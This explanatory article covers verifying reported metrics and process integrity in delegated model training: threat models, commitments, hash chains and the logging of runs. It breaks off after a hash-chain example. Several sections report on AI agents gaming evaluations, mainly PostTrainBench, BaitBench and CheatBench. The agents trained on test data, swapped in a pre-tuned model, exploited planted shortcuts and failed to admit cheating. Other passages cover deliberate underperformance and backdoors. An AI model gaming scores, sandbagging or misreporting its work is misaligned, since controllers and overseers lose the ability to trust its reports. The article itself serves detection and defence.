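# Verifying reported training metrics and process integrity in delegated machine learning

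## What delegated training is and what its report claims

In delegated training, one party (the trainer) trains a machine-learning model for another (the client). The client receives the model and a report that gives the model's accuracy and describes how it was trained. The client usually doesn't see the machines or the training run, so its decision to accept and pay for the model depends on how far it can trust the report, or on some check of it.

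Delegated training has three roles. The controller orders the training, receives the report and decides whether to accept the model. The trainer, which may be a company, a person or a program, carries out the training and reports on it. The verifier checks the report. The controller is often also the verifier, but it may appoint someone else if it lacks the equipment or the right to inspect the training process. Cryptographers usually call the trainer the prover.

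Much delegated work is fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that adapts an existing model to one job. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OVIG* that organisations can start from an open model, but delegate the fine-tuning because the hardware is expensive and many lack the expertise to run it.

### Four settings

The simplest case is a cloud provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer. The customer uploads a file of examples and picks a base model and a few settings. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes such a service for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, among others. The finished weights are delivered to the customer's own storage, along with up to ten versions saved during training. Other providers keep the weights. Under the service described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer receives the name of a model and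 sends requests to it. (OpenAI is winding that platform down and no longer accepts new users.) Such a customer cannot examine the weights, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) design the checks in *Trusting What You Cannot See* for this case.

An AI agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands over many steps without supervision, can also do the training. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, a target test, one H100 GPU and ten hours, then graded the model each agent returned. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the versions their makers had tuned. By November the gap had narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.48% for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol with one of those base models, compared with 44.81% for the maker's version. *Training LLM Agents to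 Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates such assignments in bulk for models to learn from. In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) look at the commercial version, in which an agent reads a customer's request, plans the training, and hands over a model with its documents.

Many workers may also share one job and report to a single server. In federated learning, for example, hospitals or phones each compute an update from data that stays with them, and the server combines the updates. The server is the controller and each worker is a trainer, so the controller receives many small reports each round instead of one large one. *Game of Coding* (2026) reviews a stricter arrangement for decentralised networks, in which a worker sends a proof with its result and a program on a blockchain accepts or rejects the two together.

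Lastly, a developer may report on its own training to an auditor. The developer ordered the training itself, so the auditor takes over only the controller's later duties of receiving the report and ruling on it. Ordinary users are in a similar position to the auditor. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) points out that people who rely on models from a handful of large companies get no guarantee that those companies trained the models appropriately, and that a company that has already paid for training may refuse to answer each user's questions individually. The paper proposes a certificate that the company produces once and any user can check.

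### The running example and its vocabulary

In a hypothetical but ordinary job, a company wants to sort incoming customer messages by subject, such as lost card, wrong charge or change of address. It hires a trainer to fully fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters. The trainer reports 10,000 training steps of 15,000 tokens each and an accuracy of 92%. Ding and Zhan ran a similar but smaller job, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on BANKING77, a public collection of bank customers' messages. Accuracy on messages the model had not seen rose from 32.8% to 78.4%.

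Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what a model computes. Tokens are the short pieces, words or parts of words, into which it divides text. In a training step the model processes a batch of examples and assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer. The loss measures how poor those probabilities were. For one token with probability p it is −log p, so a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and the step's loss is the average. The training program then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The collection of those slopes is the gradient, and a routine called the optimiser uses it to shift the weights so that the loss falls. Jin and colleagues write the step as

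(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = Update(θₜ, sₜ, ∇θₜ, η),

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, sₜ for the optimiser's own memory of earlier steps, ∇θₜ for the gradient and η for settings such as the learning rate, which governs the size of the shift. Full fine-tuning updates all 8 billion weights. A cheaper method, LoRA, freezes them and trains a small added set.

The whole job covers 150 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. This job therefore needs 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly five GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At the $1.95 to $4.54 per GPU-hour that Ding and Zhan give, the computing costs perhaps $10 to $23, so repeating the job may well cost less than a dispute over it. The example keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, and the same calculation applies to runs thousands of times larger, which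 few controllers could afford to repeat.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right, but a report may use a similar name for a different figure. The metrics in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* include the fraction of correctly predicted tokens. If a label has four tokens and the model predicts three of them correctly, its token accuracy on that message is 75%, even though it sent the message to the wrong department. The 92% in the example is the share of messages sorted correctly.

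It also matters which messages the model was tested on. A held-out set consists of labelled examples that the controller keeps from the trainer and uses only for testing. The validation file that many services accept differs because the customer uploads it so that the service can compute scores during the run. The trainer therefore has the file and could train on it. In the example, the 92% refers to such a validation file, and the company has kept a separate held-out set. OpenAI likewise advises customers to set examples aside before the job begins.

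A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the example model takes 16 GB. The weights are enough to use the model, but continuing the run exactly as before also requires the optimiser's memory sₜ, so Jin and colleagues save both. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, this memory adds 64 GB at four bytes per value.

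A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The standard function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the file, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. If a trainer alters a single weight, the hash of the model changes. Hashing gigabytes in sequence is slow, so Jin and colleagues cut the data into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and hash the list of resulting hashes.

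A commitment is a short value that fixes a file or a model so that nobody can change it later without detection. The simplest way to make one is to publish a hash. If outsiders could guess the content (a single label from a list of 77, say), they could hash every candidate and compare, so the committing party mixes in a random number and reveals it only when it opens the commitment. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the trainer posts its commitments before anyone draws the parts of the run to audit, so it cannot alter just those parts afterwards. A matching hash proves only that the stored data are the data the trainer committed to, and a trainer can commit to invented numbers as easily as to real ones. Jin and colleagues check whether the trainer computed the data correctly by running the computation again.

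### Three claims in one report

The record that OpenAI returns for a finished training job lists the base model, training file, number of passes through the data, batch size, random seed and number of trained tokens. Each saved checkpoint also comes with a validation loss and a token accuracy, which are 0.134 and 0.874 in OpenAI's sample. The first group of entries describes how the model was trained, while the second measures how well each checkpoint performs.

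An outcome claim is a statement about the finished model, such as its accuracy on a stated test. Anyone who can query the model and has suitable test data can check the claim without knowing how the model was trained.

A process claim is a statement about how the trainer made the model: its data, steps, settings or computing time. Jin and colleagues define it precisely as the claim that the trainer started from a base model with a known hash, executed T steps on dataset D under the agreed settings, and obtained the final checkpoint. Su and colleagues add the details a second party would need to repeat the work, including the batch order, the source of randomness and the numerical precision. The customer's bill often depends on process claims too. Google Cloud charges for the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, and under Together AI's *Pricing* the rate per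 token depends on whether the job was LoRA or full fine-tuning.

The report also claims that the delivered model is the one it describes. If the customer never receives the weights, this claim has to cover the model that answers the customer's requests, both now and later. OpenAI's record links the report to the model by a name, which, unlike a hash, does not identify a specific set of weights.

Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false. The table shows three ways the trainer of the message-sorting model could make this happen. The claims about accuracy and the steps describe the model in the report, even if the company receives a different one.

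| What the trainer did | Accuracy is 92% | 10,000 steps as ordered | Delivered model is the reported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a ready-made model that scores 92%, reported it as newly trained, delivered a smaller and weaker one | True | False | False |
| Ran every step, got a model that scores 78%, reported 92%, delivered an older version by mistake | False | True | False |
| Stopped after 5,000 steps at 78%, reported the full run and 92%, delivered that same model | False | False | True |

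Researchers have observed these failures in practice. In experiments by Rank and colleagues, the agent Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to fine-tune its assigned base model. It then submitted a version already tuned by the base model's developer, and admitted this in a comment in its script. Any score measured on that submission would have been genuine, but the agent had falsely implied that it trained the model from the assigned base. A controller looking only at the score would have accepted the submission. Rank and colleagues found the substitution because they had a second language model read each run's code.

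The opposite failure is a run that happened as reported but produced a worthless model. Ding and Zhan call this a run that trains but doesn't learn, and they produced it deliberately by corrupting the training labels. With swapped labels, Qwen3-8B scored 3.8% on held-out messages, down from 32.8% before training. With noisy labels it scored 33.5%, which is no real gain. The runs finished and passed the routine checks on training health, so their logs could have been complete and accurate even though the training had failed. The experiment shows that this failure can occur, but doesn't measure how often agents cause it. When four current agents handled 38 deliveries on tasks that the researchers had first confirmed to be learnable, all 38 models passed the accuracy test. However, 31 of the deliveries failed on the accompanying model cards, cost reports or registration checks, partly because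 agents had rearranged a required format, which can make a report defective without making its claims false.

### What a check has to offer

Whatever makes a report false, be it a wish to save on computing or a plain mistake, a useful check needs two properties that cryptographers have defined with some care. Completeness means that an honest report passes. Soundness means that a false report fails, except with a small stated probability. In symbols, for small error rates α and β:

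Pr[accept] ≥ 1 − α when the claim is true and the trainer follows the procedure,

Pr[accept] ≤ β when the claim is false, whatever the trainer does.

For some computations α can be zero. *Maverick* (2026) covers a client that delegates matrix-vector multiplication to a server, and its definition of completeness requires the right answer whenever both sides are honest. Two honest training runs, however, can differ slightly because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round differently. Su and colleagues therefore have to set a tolerance, and under fixed settings they observed a wrongful rejection rate below 0.5%. But if an audit examines 20 pieces of a run and each carries an independent 0.5% risk of wrongful rejection, an honest trainer fails nearly one audit in ten.

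Soundness is always defined for a particular claim. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller asking $1,000,000 for a model with "80% accuracy on validation set" and a buyer deciding whether to accept. The definition Shafer presents requires that, however the seller cheats, with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer either rejects or ends up with a model whose error is within ε of the best in a given class. This guarantee is about the outcome and would hold even if the seller had lied about every training step. Su and colleagues instead check the training process, and aim to catch only departures that leave a detectable trace in the gradients.

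The chance that an accepted report is false differs from β because it also depends on how many trainers cheat. For a check with α = 0.5% and β = 5%, about one accepted report in 2,000 will be false if one report in a hundred is false, and about one in 21 if half of all reports are false.

The check must also take less work than repeating the training or, as Shafer puts it, "Verification must be cheaper than learning". That work includes both the verifier's work and the extra work the check imposes on an honest trainer. Su and colleagues report that their scheme adds 14.3% to the computation of an unverified run, excluding a one-time calibration. For the message-sorting job, that would be less than one GPU-hour.

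Some controllers and trainers also need secrecy, but for different things. A provider with a proprietary model will not show its weights to a customer, so Jin and colleagues run the check inside protected hardware on the provider's premises and release only the verdict. A customer may want to hide its data. *Maverick* sets the strict requirement that the server learn nothing about the client's input, but only for a single multiplication, not a training run. Su and colleagues offer no data privacy once a dispute opens part of a run for replay. In the running example, the company will own the weights, so they don't need to be hidden from it. But the messages contain customers' names and account details, and an outside verifier would have to read them to replay training steps.

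## Why a training report may be false

The company in the running example received a report of 92% accuracy from a trainer whose work it did not watch. If the report is false, the trainer may have made a mistake, skipped computation to save money, gamed the score or tampered with the model. The reason affects which claim is false and how hard the trainer will try to get the report accepted. Security researchers use a threat model to describe an opponent's goals, knowledge and access.

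### Five kinds of trainer

The table gives a threat model for each kind of trainer. One trainer can fit several rows. For example, a provider might skip steps and then inflate the score to hide the resulting drop in performance.

| Trainer | Motive | Knowledge | Access | Claim it makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | None, since it believes the report | Unaware of the error | Data, code and any test files it holds | Usually the accuracy; also the process claim if a bug changed the data or settings |
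| Cost-cutting | To save computing, or bill for work it did not do | The full order, and often the method of checking | The whole run and its logs, and often the machines that serve the model | The process claim, or the claim that the delivered model is the reported one |
| Score-seeking | Payment, acceptance or a ranking that depends on the score | Which test counts, and perhaps its questions | Data, code, and the test itself or repeated scoring on it | The accuracy, if the reader takes it to hold for new examples |
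| Malicious | To make the model misbehave on chosen inputs | The trigger, which the controller does not know | Data, weights and the whole run | The process claim; the accuracy usually stays true |
| Seeking a low score | To avoid rules or costs that a high score triggers | The threshold and the test | The prompts and settings of the test, sometimes the training too | The accuracy, which it understates |

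Test questions can get into the training data by accident. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two Nvidia models, warns that data gathered from many sources can contain paraphrased or translated test questions, which a search for matching text misses. The model then scores higher than it should. Developers also use test scores to choose which checkpoint to keep, so inflated scores may lead them to keep a worse model. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a study that re-created a popular set of school mathematics problems and found accuracy up to 8% lower on the new version. An error that large would leave the message-sorting model at roughly 84% on new messages, which neither the careless trainer nor the company would expect.

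A provider may also misreport training deliberately to save money. *ReplayAudit* (2026) sorts the ways a dishonest fine-tuning provider might deviate from the agreed training into seven families. Some directly reduce computing, such as skipping steps, shrinking batches or starting from a cheaper base model. Others involve forged files, altered settings, manipulated randomness or a training history rewritten afterwards. These are possible deviations, and *ReplayAudit* does not demonstrate every family in a live run. Lower numerical precision (storing each number in fewer bits) also saves time, and it is one of the deviations on which Su and colleagues test OVIG.

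In the running example, stopping after 5,000 of the 10,000 steps would save about two and a half GPU-hours, worth $5 to $12. Few contractors would risk losing a customer for that, but stopping a $10 million run halfway would save $5 million. A provider that keeps the weights can also save money after training ends. Jin and colleagues point out that it could answer requests with the base model instead of the fine-tuned one, or return stored answers without running a model.

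Su and colleagues assume that such a provider knows the whole task and the rules of the check, controls the hardware and the data, and prepares the evidence itself. Its only limits are the commitments it must post before the audit. This assumption is cautious, and sensible for any check whose rules the controller must publish.

A trainer seeking a high score may train on the test data, but it can also inflate its score without using forbidden data, by reporting the best of many tries. Suppose the validation file holds 500 messages and the trainer makes ten versions of the model, each of which would sort 90% of new messages correctly. The measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score about 1.54 standard deviations, or 2 points, above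 the true 90%. The trainer can then report about 92% without falsifying any number in its log.

The malicious trainer is harder to catch with a test, because it wants the model to do well on ordinary inputs. Jin and colleagues describe a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. They note that a single employee could plant one, so an honest provider could still sign a false report. In the message-sorting model, a backdoor could send any message with a chosen phrase to the wrong department. If no test message contains the phrase, the accuracy is still 92%. Su and colleagues built a related attack and found that it could change selected predictions while the average benchmark score hardly changed. *ReplayAudit* does not cover a provider that commits to a harmful dataset and trains on it exactly as declared, in which case every claim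 in the provider's report could be true.

Finally, some trainers would prefer a low score. Developers now test for dangerous abilities and match their safeguards to the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests under the company's scaling policy relating to chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than its Mythos 5 model, and gave it safeguards similar to those on two models of intermediate ability. Nothing here indicates that anyone lowered a score, but a less scrupulous developer has a motive to do so where a lower result means lighter safeguards. A contractor paid a bonus for improvement also has a motive to lower the base model's score, because that makes the training look better.

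Such a trainer could report a low figure without inventing it. In the experiments of Rank and colleagues, the untouched base models scored 7.5% with the benchmark's standard prompts. The same models averaged 18.1% when given a few worked examples and no chat formatting. The researchers had a good reason to keep the weaker prompts, since they wanted to measure the effect of training alone, but a trainer could choose the same prompts just to get a low score. Rank and colleagues also cite a demonstration that models can deliberately underperform in machine-learning experiments without a basic monitor detecting it.

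### PostTrainBench: cheating that nobody planted

The best evidence on score-seeking trainers concerns AI agents, because researchers can run the same job many times and read everything the agent did. PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026, has 28 jobs, pairing each of four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with each of seven public benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, tool use, health advice and creative writing. The agent gets ten hours on one H100 GPU and open access to the internet, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings.

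The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test data, changing the scoring program, and submitting any model that the agent did not fine-tune from the assigned base. The agent may score its work on the benchmark any number of times, so it may try several versions and keep the best. After each run, a judge (a coding agent running GPT-5.1 Codex) reads the code and decides whether the agent used test data or a forbidden model. A run that fails this inspection receives the untouched base model's score.

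The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of the newer agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, received 12 of them in 84 runs, eight on a single coding benchmark. Kimi K2.5 broke the data rule on four benchmarks and MiniMax M2.5 on two, while GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Kimi K2.5 also submitted the off-the-shelf model described earlier, which was the only case of substitution. The version that Rank and colleagues published at the ICML conference describes the same kinds of misconduct and reports a higher average for the best agent, 27.9%.

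The violations ranged from blatant to indirect. Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it. Others copied test questions into data they labelled as synthetic, or studied which questions the model was failing and generated training data to match. In at least one run, Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test, which a human engineer could easily do by accident.

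Intent is often hard to establish even with the full record. One benchmark's public files include a section named "train" that holds the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking, which they define as raising a score without improving the model's real ability, but they also write that the agent failed to recognise what the section contained. In another run, the same agent noted that it must not use a certain paid service to generate data, then used it anyway after several hours and failed attempts. The researchers think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see. Both cases could fit either the careless trainer or the score-seeking one in the threat table, and the resulting scores are equally unreliable.

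The link that Rank and colleagues see between ability and rule-breaking rests largely on one agent, which scored highest and broke the rules most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, at 21.6%, and was never flagged, while Kimi K2.5 used the widest range of forbidden strategies but averaged only 10.3%. Their observation that agents cheated without being prompted to is more convincing, because the agents had been given the rules and in many cases restated them.

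### BaitBench: shortcuts planted on purpose

PostTrainBench shows that agents cheat, but not how many chances to cheat they passed up. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) put a known shortcut into every task and counted how often agents took it. Each of the three tasks uses a table of artificial data with 50 numeric columns. The agent edits a prediction program to improve its score on a public test, which it can run as often as it likes. *BaitBench* then runs the final program on a hidden test with the shortcut removed.

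In the task on overlapping sources, several rows come from the same source, such as one user or one device. The target value for a row from source e is

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise,

where x stands for the 50 columns, β for fixed coefficients that a model can learn, and b_e for an offset peculiar to that source. The learnable part accounts for about 40% of the variation in y, the offset for another 40% and noise for the rest. An honest model can explain at most the first 40%. Every source in the public test also appears four times in the training data, however, so a program that averages those four values can explain roughly 75%. The hidden test contains only new sources, and the advantage disappears.

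In another task, the training data contains near-copies of each public test row, with the same labels. The third task is impossible because its labels are random, with two equally likely values. No legitimate method can beat 50% accuracy except by luck, so the right response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents on three dataset sizes, with ten variants of each task and size. They ran everything twice, once with a plain instruction to optimise the score and once with an added rule that gains from leakage, duplication or overlapping sources do not count. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged 1,258 runs. Averaged over both judges, 57.1% of the runs exploited a shortcut.

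| Agent | All runs | Plain instruction | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

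Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. In the other 79 runs, the rate was 46.8%.

Exploitation depended more on the task than on the agent. The judges found it in 82.5% of runs with overlapping sources and 72.5% of those with near-copies, but in only 16.3% of the coin-flip runs. In the coin-flip task, the only one scored by accuracy, the median accuracy was 0.250 higher on the public test than on the hidden one in runs where the judges found exploitation, compared with 0.005 higher in the other coin-flip runs. An agent could therefore report about 75% accuracy when the best achievable accuracy is 50%.

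The added rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.5), and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the fall. The rule had more effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule. Adding the rule raised the share of write-ups that questioned the method's validity from 9.7% to 26.5%, though the agents still submitted the exploit. A controller who read the trainer's notes as well as the score would have caught some of these exploits.

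The judges were told to count any submission whose public score did not carry over to the hidden test, even if it came from ordinary optimisation, so the 57.1% is not the share of agents that lied. Under the plain instruction, the agents were not told that the program must work on new sources, and their sample log listed an average by group as one of the experiments, so a reasonable analyst might have tried such an average. The 54.0% under the added rule is better evidence of rule-breaking, because that rule explicitly named overlapping sources.

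### Can a language model judge these runs?

Both benchmarks use language models to decide what counts as cheating. The PostTrainBench judge examines the code an agent wrote, so it could miss test questions inside a dataset that the code downloads, or mistake legitimate practice material for the test. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may make both kinds of error but do not estimate how often, so the 23 flags are best treated as a rough count.

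Prasad and colleagues checked their judges more thoroughly. The two gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also computed Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if each judge handed out its verdicts at random in its usual proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Overall κ was 0.872. On the coin-flip task it fell to 0.52, despite 86.4% agreement, because both judges clear most of those runs and would agree on about 72% of them by chance.

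The two judges set different thresholds for luck on that task because the public test in its smallest version has only 20 rows, so random guessing often scores 60% or 65%. Leaving the task out raises the overall exploitation rate to 77.5%, so the judges' disagreement on it does not inflate the overall rate. With GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, as a third judge, the rate for all three tasks was 59.5%.

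Models that agree with each other can still be wrong, because they may share blind spots. Apollo Research (2026) found that models from one developer, Anthropic in particular, tend to give very similar judgments, and that averaging across developers works better than asking one model repeatedly. BaitBench's judges came from different companies, and neither was clearly more lenient towards its own company's agents, but each matched the human on only 19 of 25 runs where the human had reached a clear verdict. On 23 runs where the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human 18 times. BaitBench deliberately concentrated on difficult cases for this comparison, so the error rate over all runs is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

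The gap between public and hidden scores does not fully confirm the judges' verdicts either, because the judges could see both scores when they decided. This is a smaller problem for a controller than for a researcher, because a 25-point fall on a hidden test is reason enough to reject a model, whatever the trainer intended. The verdict becomes important when the controller is deciding whether to give the same trainer another job.

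### From planted shortcuts to ordinary jobs

BaitBench plants shortcuts in its tasks, so it measures how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. The share of false reports in ordinary work also depends on how often shortcuts arise, which BaitBench cannot measure. If one job in 20 offered a shortcut and agents took it 57.1% of the time, about 3% of reports would be false. If half the jobs did, the figure would be 29%. Prasad and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how often agents will pursue inflated scores when they can. That seems too strong, because the shortcut was often the easiest way to get a good score in these tasks. When the datasets grew from 100 rows to 100,000, which probably made honest learning easier, the overall rate of shortcut-taking fell from 70.7% to 47.9%.

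The researchers' own pilot runs, which had no planted shortcuts, gave mixed results. Five agents worked on an open-source project for improving the training of a small language model, and none clearly cheated, even when the researchers added pressure and unrealistic targets. The researchers then ran PostTrainBench jobs without the four rules that forbid particular kinds of cheating, and agents cheated in four of five runs. These samples are very small, but they fit the view that the task and its instructions matter at least as much as the agent.

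False scores also occur outside tests designed to provoke them. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run at the AI company whose score on a coding benchmark jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, enough for first place on the public ranking. Staff became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they found that the model had learned to exploit a loophole. The company nearly accepted a false score even though it had every reason to want a true one. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports multiple instances of both cheating and reward hacking on another coding benchmark. The organisers give an attempt a score of zero if the model exploited a loophole, but take down the whole submission if they find cheating.

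Newer models do not all behave like those in BaitBench. In *CheatBench*, released in September, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, with a way to cheat available, such as a file containing the answers. The rate of attempted cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% for Claude Fable 5.1, 47% for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for Kimi K3, 72% for GPT-6 Sol, 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78% for Grok 4.7. None of the categories is model training, and an agent that behaved well in one category could still cheat in another. GPT-6 Sol never sought out the existing fix in software tasks, but it cheated in every episode of the office-work category. Rewriting one sentence of a chess task also sharply reduced the cheating rate. The researchers caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

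It is unclear whether newer models cheat more or less than older ones. Phan and colleagues found that older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than current ones on matched tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's result fits that account, but current models vary widely, so a controller needs evidence about the specific agent it plans to use.

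A trainer that breaks a rule but discloses it has not given a false report, so honesty afterwards matters as much as conduct during the run. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 to 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All of them attempted to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. A controller should therefore still ask the agent whether it cheated, since asking takes little effort, but should not depend on the answer.

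When a team of agents shares a job, cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34% of the agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. A controller that catches one false result from such a team therefore has reason to recheck the other agents' results.

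## Recording a run so that its report can be checked

To check a report, a controller first needs to know where each number came from. The training program can send its own metrics, a separate program can collect them from the training program's output, or the controller can test the delivered model.

### How metrics reach the controller

Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers, supports both sending and collecting. Kubeflow's *TrainJob Progress and Training Metrics* describes how a training program sends its progress, loss and accuracy to a server, which copies them into the job's status. Programs built on the Hugging Face Transformers library do this automatically, and others can send an ordinary web request. The server checks a token that ties each request to one job, so an outsider can't report on someone else's run. The documentation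 describes no check on the numbers. Its sample request contains a fixed loss of 0.15 and a fixed accuracy of 0.92. A program could send those two constants without training anything, and the job's status would show the 92% accuracy that the company in the running example hoped for.

Kubeflow's tuning tool, Katib, tries different settings for a model and compares the results. According to Kubeflow's *How to Configure Metrics Collector*, a helper program normally runs beside the training program and searches its printed output for a name, an equals sign and a number, such as "loss=3.0e-02". Katib also lets training programs send results directly. Results collected by the helper are no more independent than those sent directly, because the training program produces both. In the documentation's example of direct reporting, the program waits five seconds, multiplies one of its settings by four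 and reports the product as its result.

The platform also keeps some records of its own. Kubeflow's *API Reference* lists four job statuses (Created, Running, Complete and Failed) and a record of events, such as changes in the state of the job's containers (the isolated environments in which its programs run). In version 2.2, Kubeflow (2026) added a time limit, after which the platform stops the job and marks it as failed. That version also rejects changes to a job's software image (the package of files from which its containers start) once the job exists.

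| Entry | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, accuracy and other metrics | Training program | The program sent or printed these numbers |
| Percentage complete, time remaining | Training program | The same |
| Time of the last update, in a direct web request | Training program | The same |
| Job that sent the update | Platform, from the token | The sender held that job's token |
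| Status and events | Platform | When the containers ran and whether they failed |
| Software image, number of machines | The order, which the platform carries out | What the platform started, but not what the program did next |

A program that sleeps for five hours and exits without an error is also marked Complete. The platform's entries are independent evidence only if the trainer doesn't run the platform. If the company rents the machines and an AI agent trains the model on them, the company can rely on the recorded times. If a contractor uses its own cluster, the company has to trust the contractor for every row.

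A controller that runs its own test on the delivered model doesn't need any of these numbers, provided that the trainer can't access the test. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents modify training and inference systems, keeps its evaluation code and reference values outside the agent's environment. The agent can edit or delete files in its own copy without affecting the program that scores it. The benchmark also uses hashes to tie its reference values to particular files, and a submission with the wrong files fails before scoring begins.

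### A model report for the running example

A report is easier to check if it identifies every file and setting exactly. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a training record should contain: the versions and hashes of the data, the code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of processor, the start and end times, a checksum of the log, and hashes of the resulting files. They propose recording the settings and seeds as hashes, but a company that wants to re-run training steps needs the actual values, so the report below gives them. It also includes the accuracy and the number of test messages. The hashes are invented and shortened.

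| Entry | Reported value | How the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 billion parameters, hash a41c… | Hash the public copy |
| Training data | 500,000 messages averaging 100 tokens, hash 07be… | Hash the file it supplied |
| Code and software image | Hash c95d… | Hash the files the trainer hands over |
| Settings | Full fine-tuning, AdamW, learning rate 0.00001, 150 messages per step, three passes | Compare with the order, then re-run some steps |
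| Random seed | 1234 | Re-run some steps |
| Hardware and time | Four H100s for 75 minutes | Compare with the platform's record and the arithmetic below |
| Step log | 10,000 entries, one combined hash | Ask to see chosen entries |
| Final weights | Hash 5d20… | Hash the delivered files |
| Validation file | 500 messages, hash e8f3… | Hash the file it supplied |
| Accuracy | 460 of 500 messages, or 92% | Run the delivered model on the file |

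The company can check the entries for the base model, the two data files and the final weights in minutes. However, a correct hash for the training data shows only that the trainer named the right file, not that the trainer used it. The number of test messages also matters, because 92% of 500 messages is much stronger evidence than 92% of 25, and the percentage alone doesn't show how many messages were tested.

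### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The step log needs its own commitment, or the trainer could rewrite it when a dispute begins. A single hash of the whole file would be enough, but the company would then need the whole file to check any one entry. Hash chains and Merkle trees combine many hashes into one, and each has a practical advantage over the single hash.

Suppose the trainer logs the loss at steps 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000, and the values are 0.912, 0.455, 0.310 and 0.268. A real log would use SHA-256. The toy function below has small enough numbers to check by hand, with each loss multiplied by 1,000:

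H(a, b) = the remainder when 31a + 17b is divided by 997.

In a hash chain, the trainer combines each entry xᵢ with the hash before it, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), starting from h₀ = 0. The first hash is 549, the remainder of 17 × 912 = 15,504. The trainer gives the company the last hash, 604, but later decides that the loss at step 5,000 should have been 0.355.

| Step | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | New hash |
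|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 912 | 549 | 912 | 549 |
| 5,000 | 455 | 826 | 355 | 123 |
| 7,500 | 310 | 966 | 310 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 268 | 604 | 268 | 987 |

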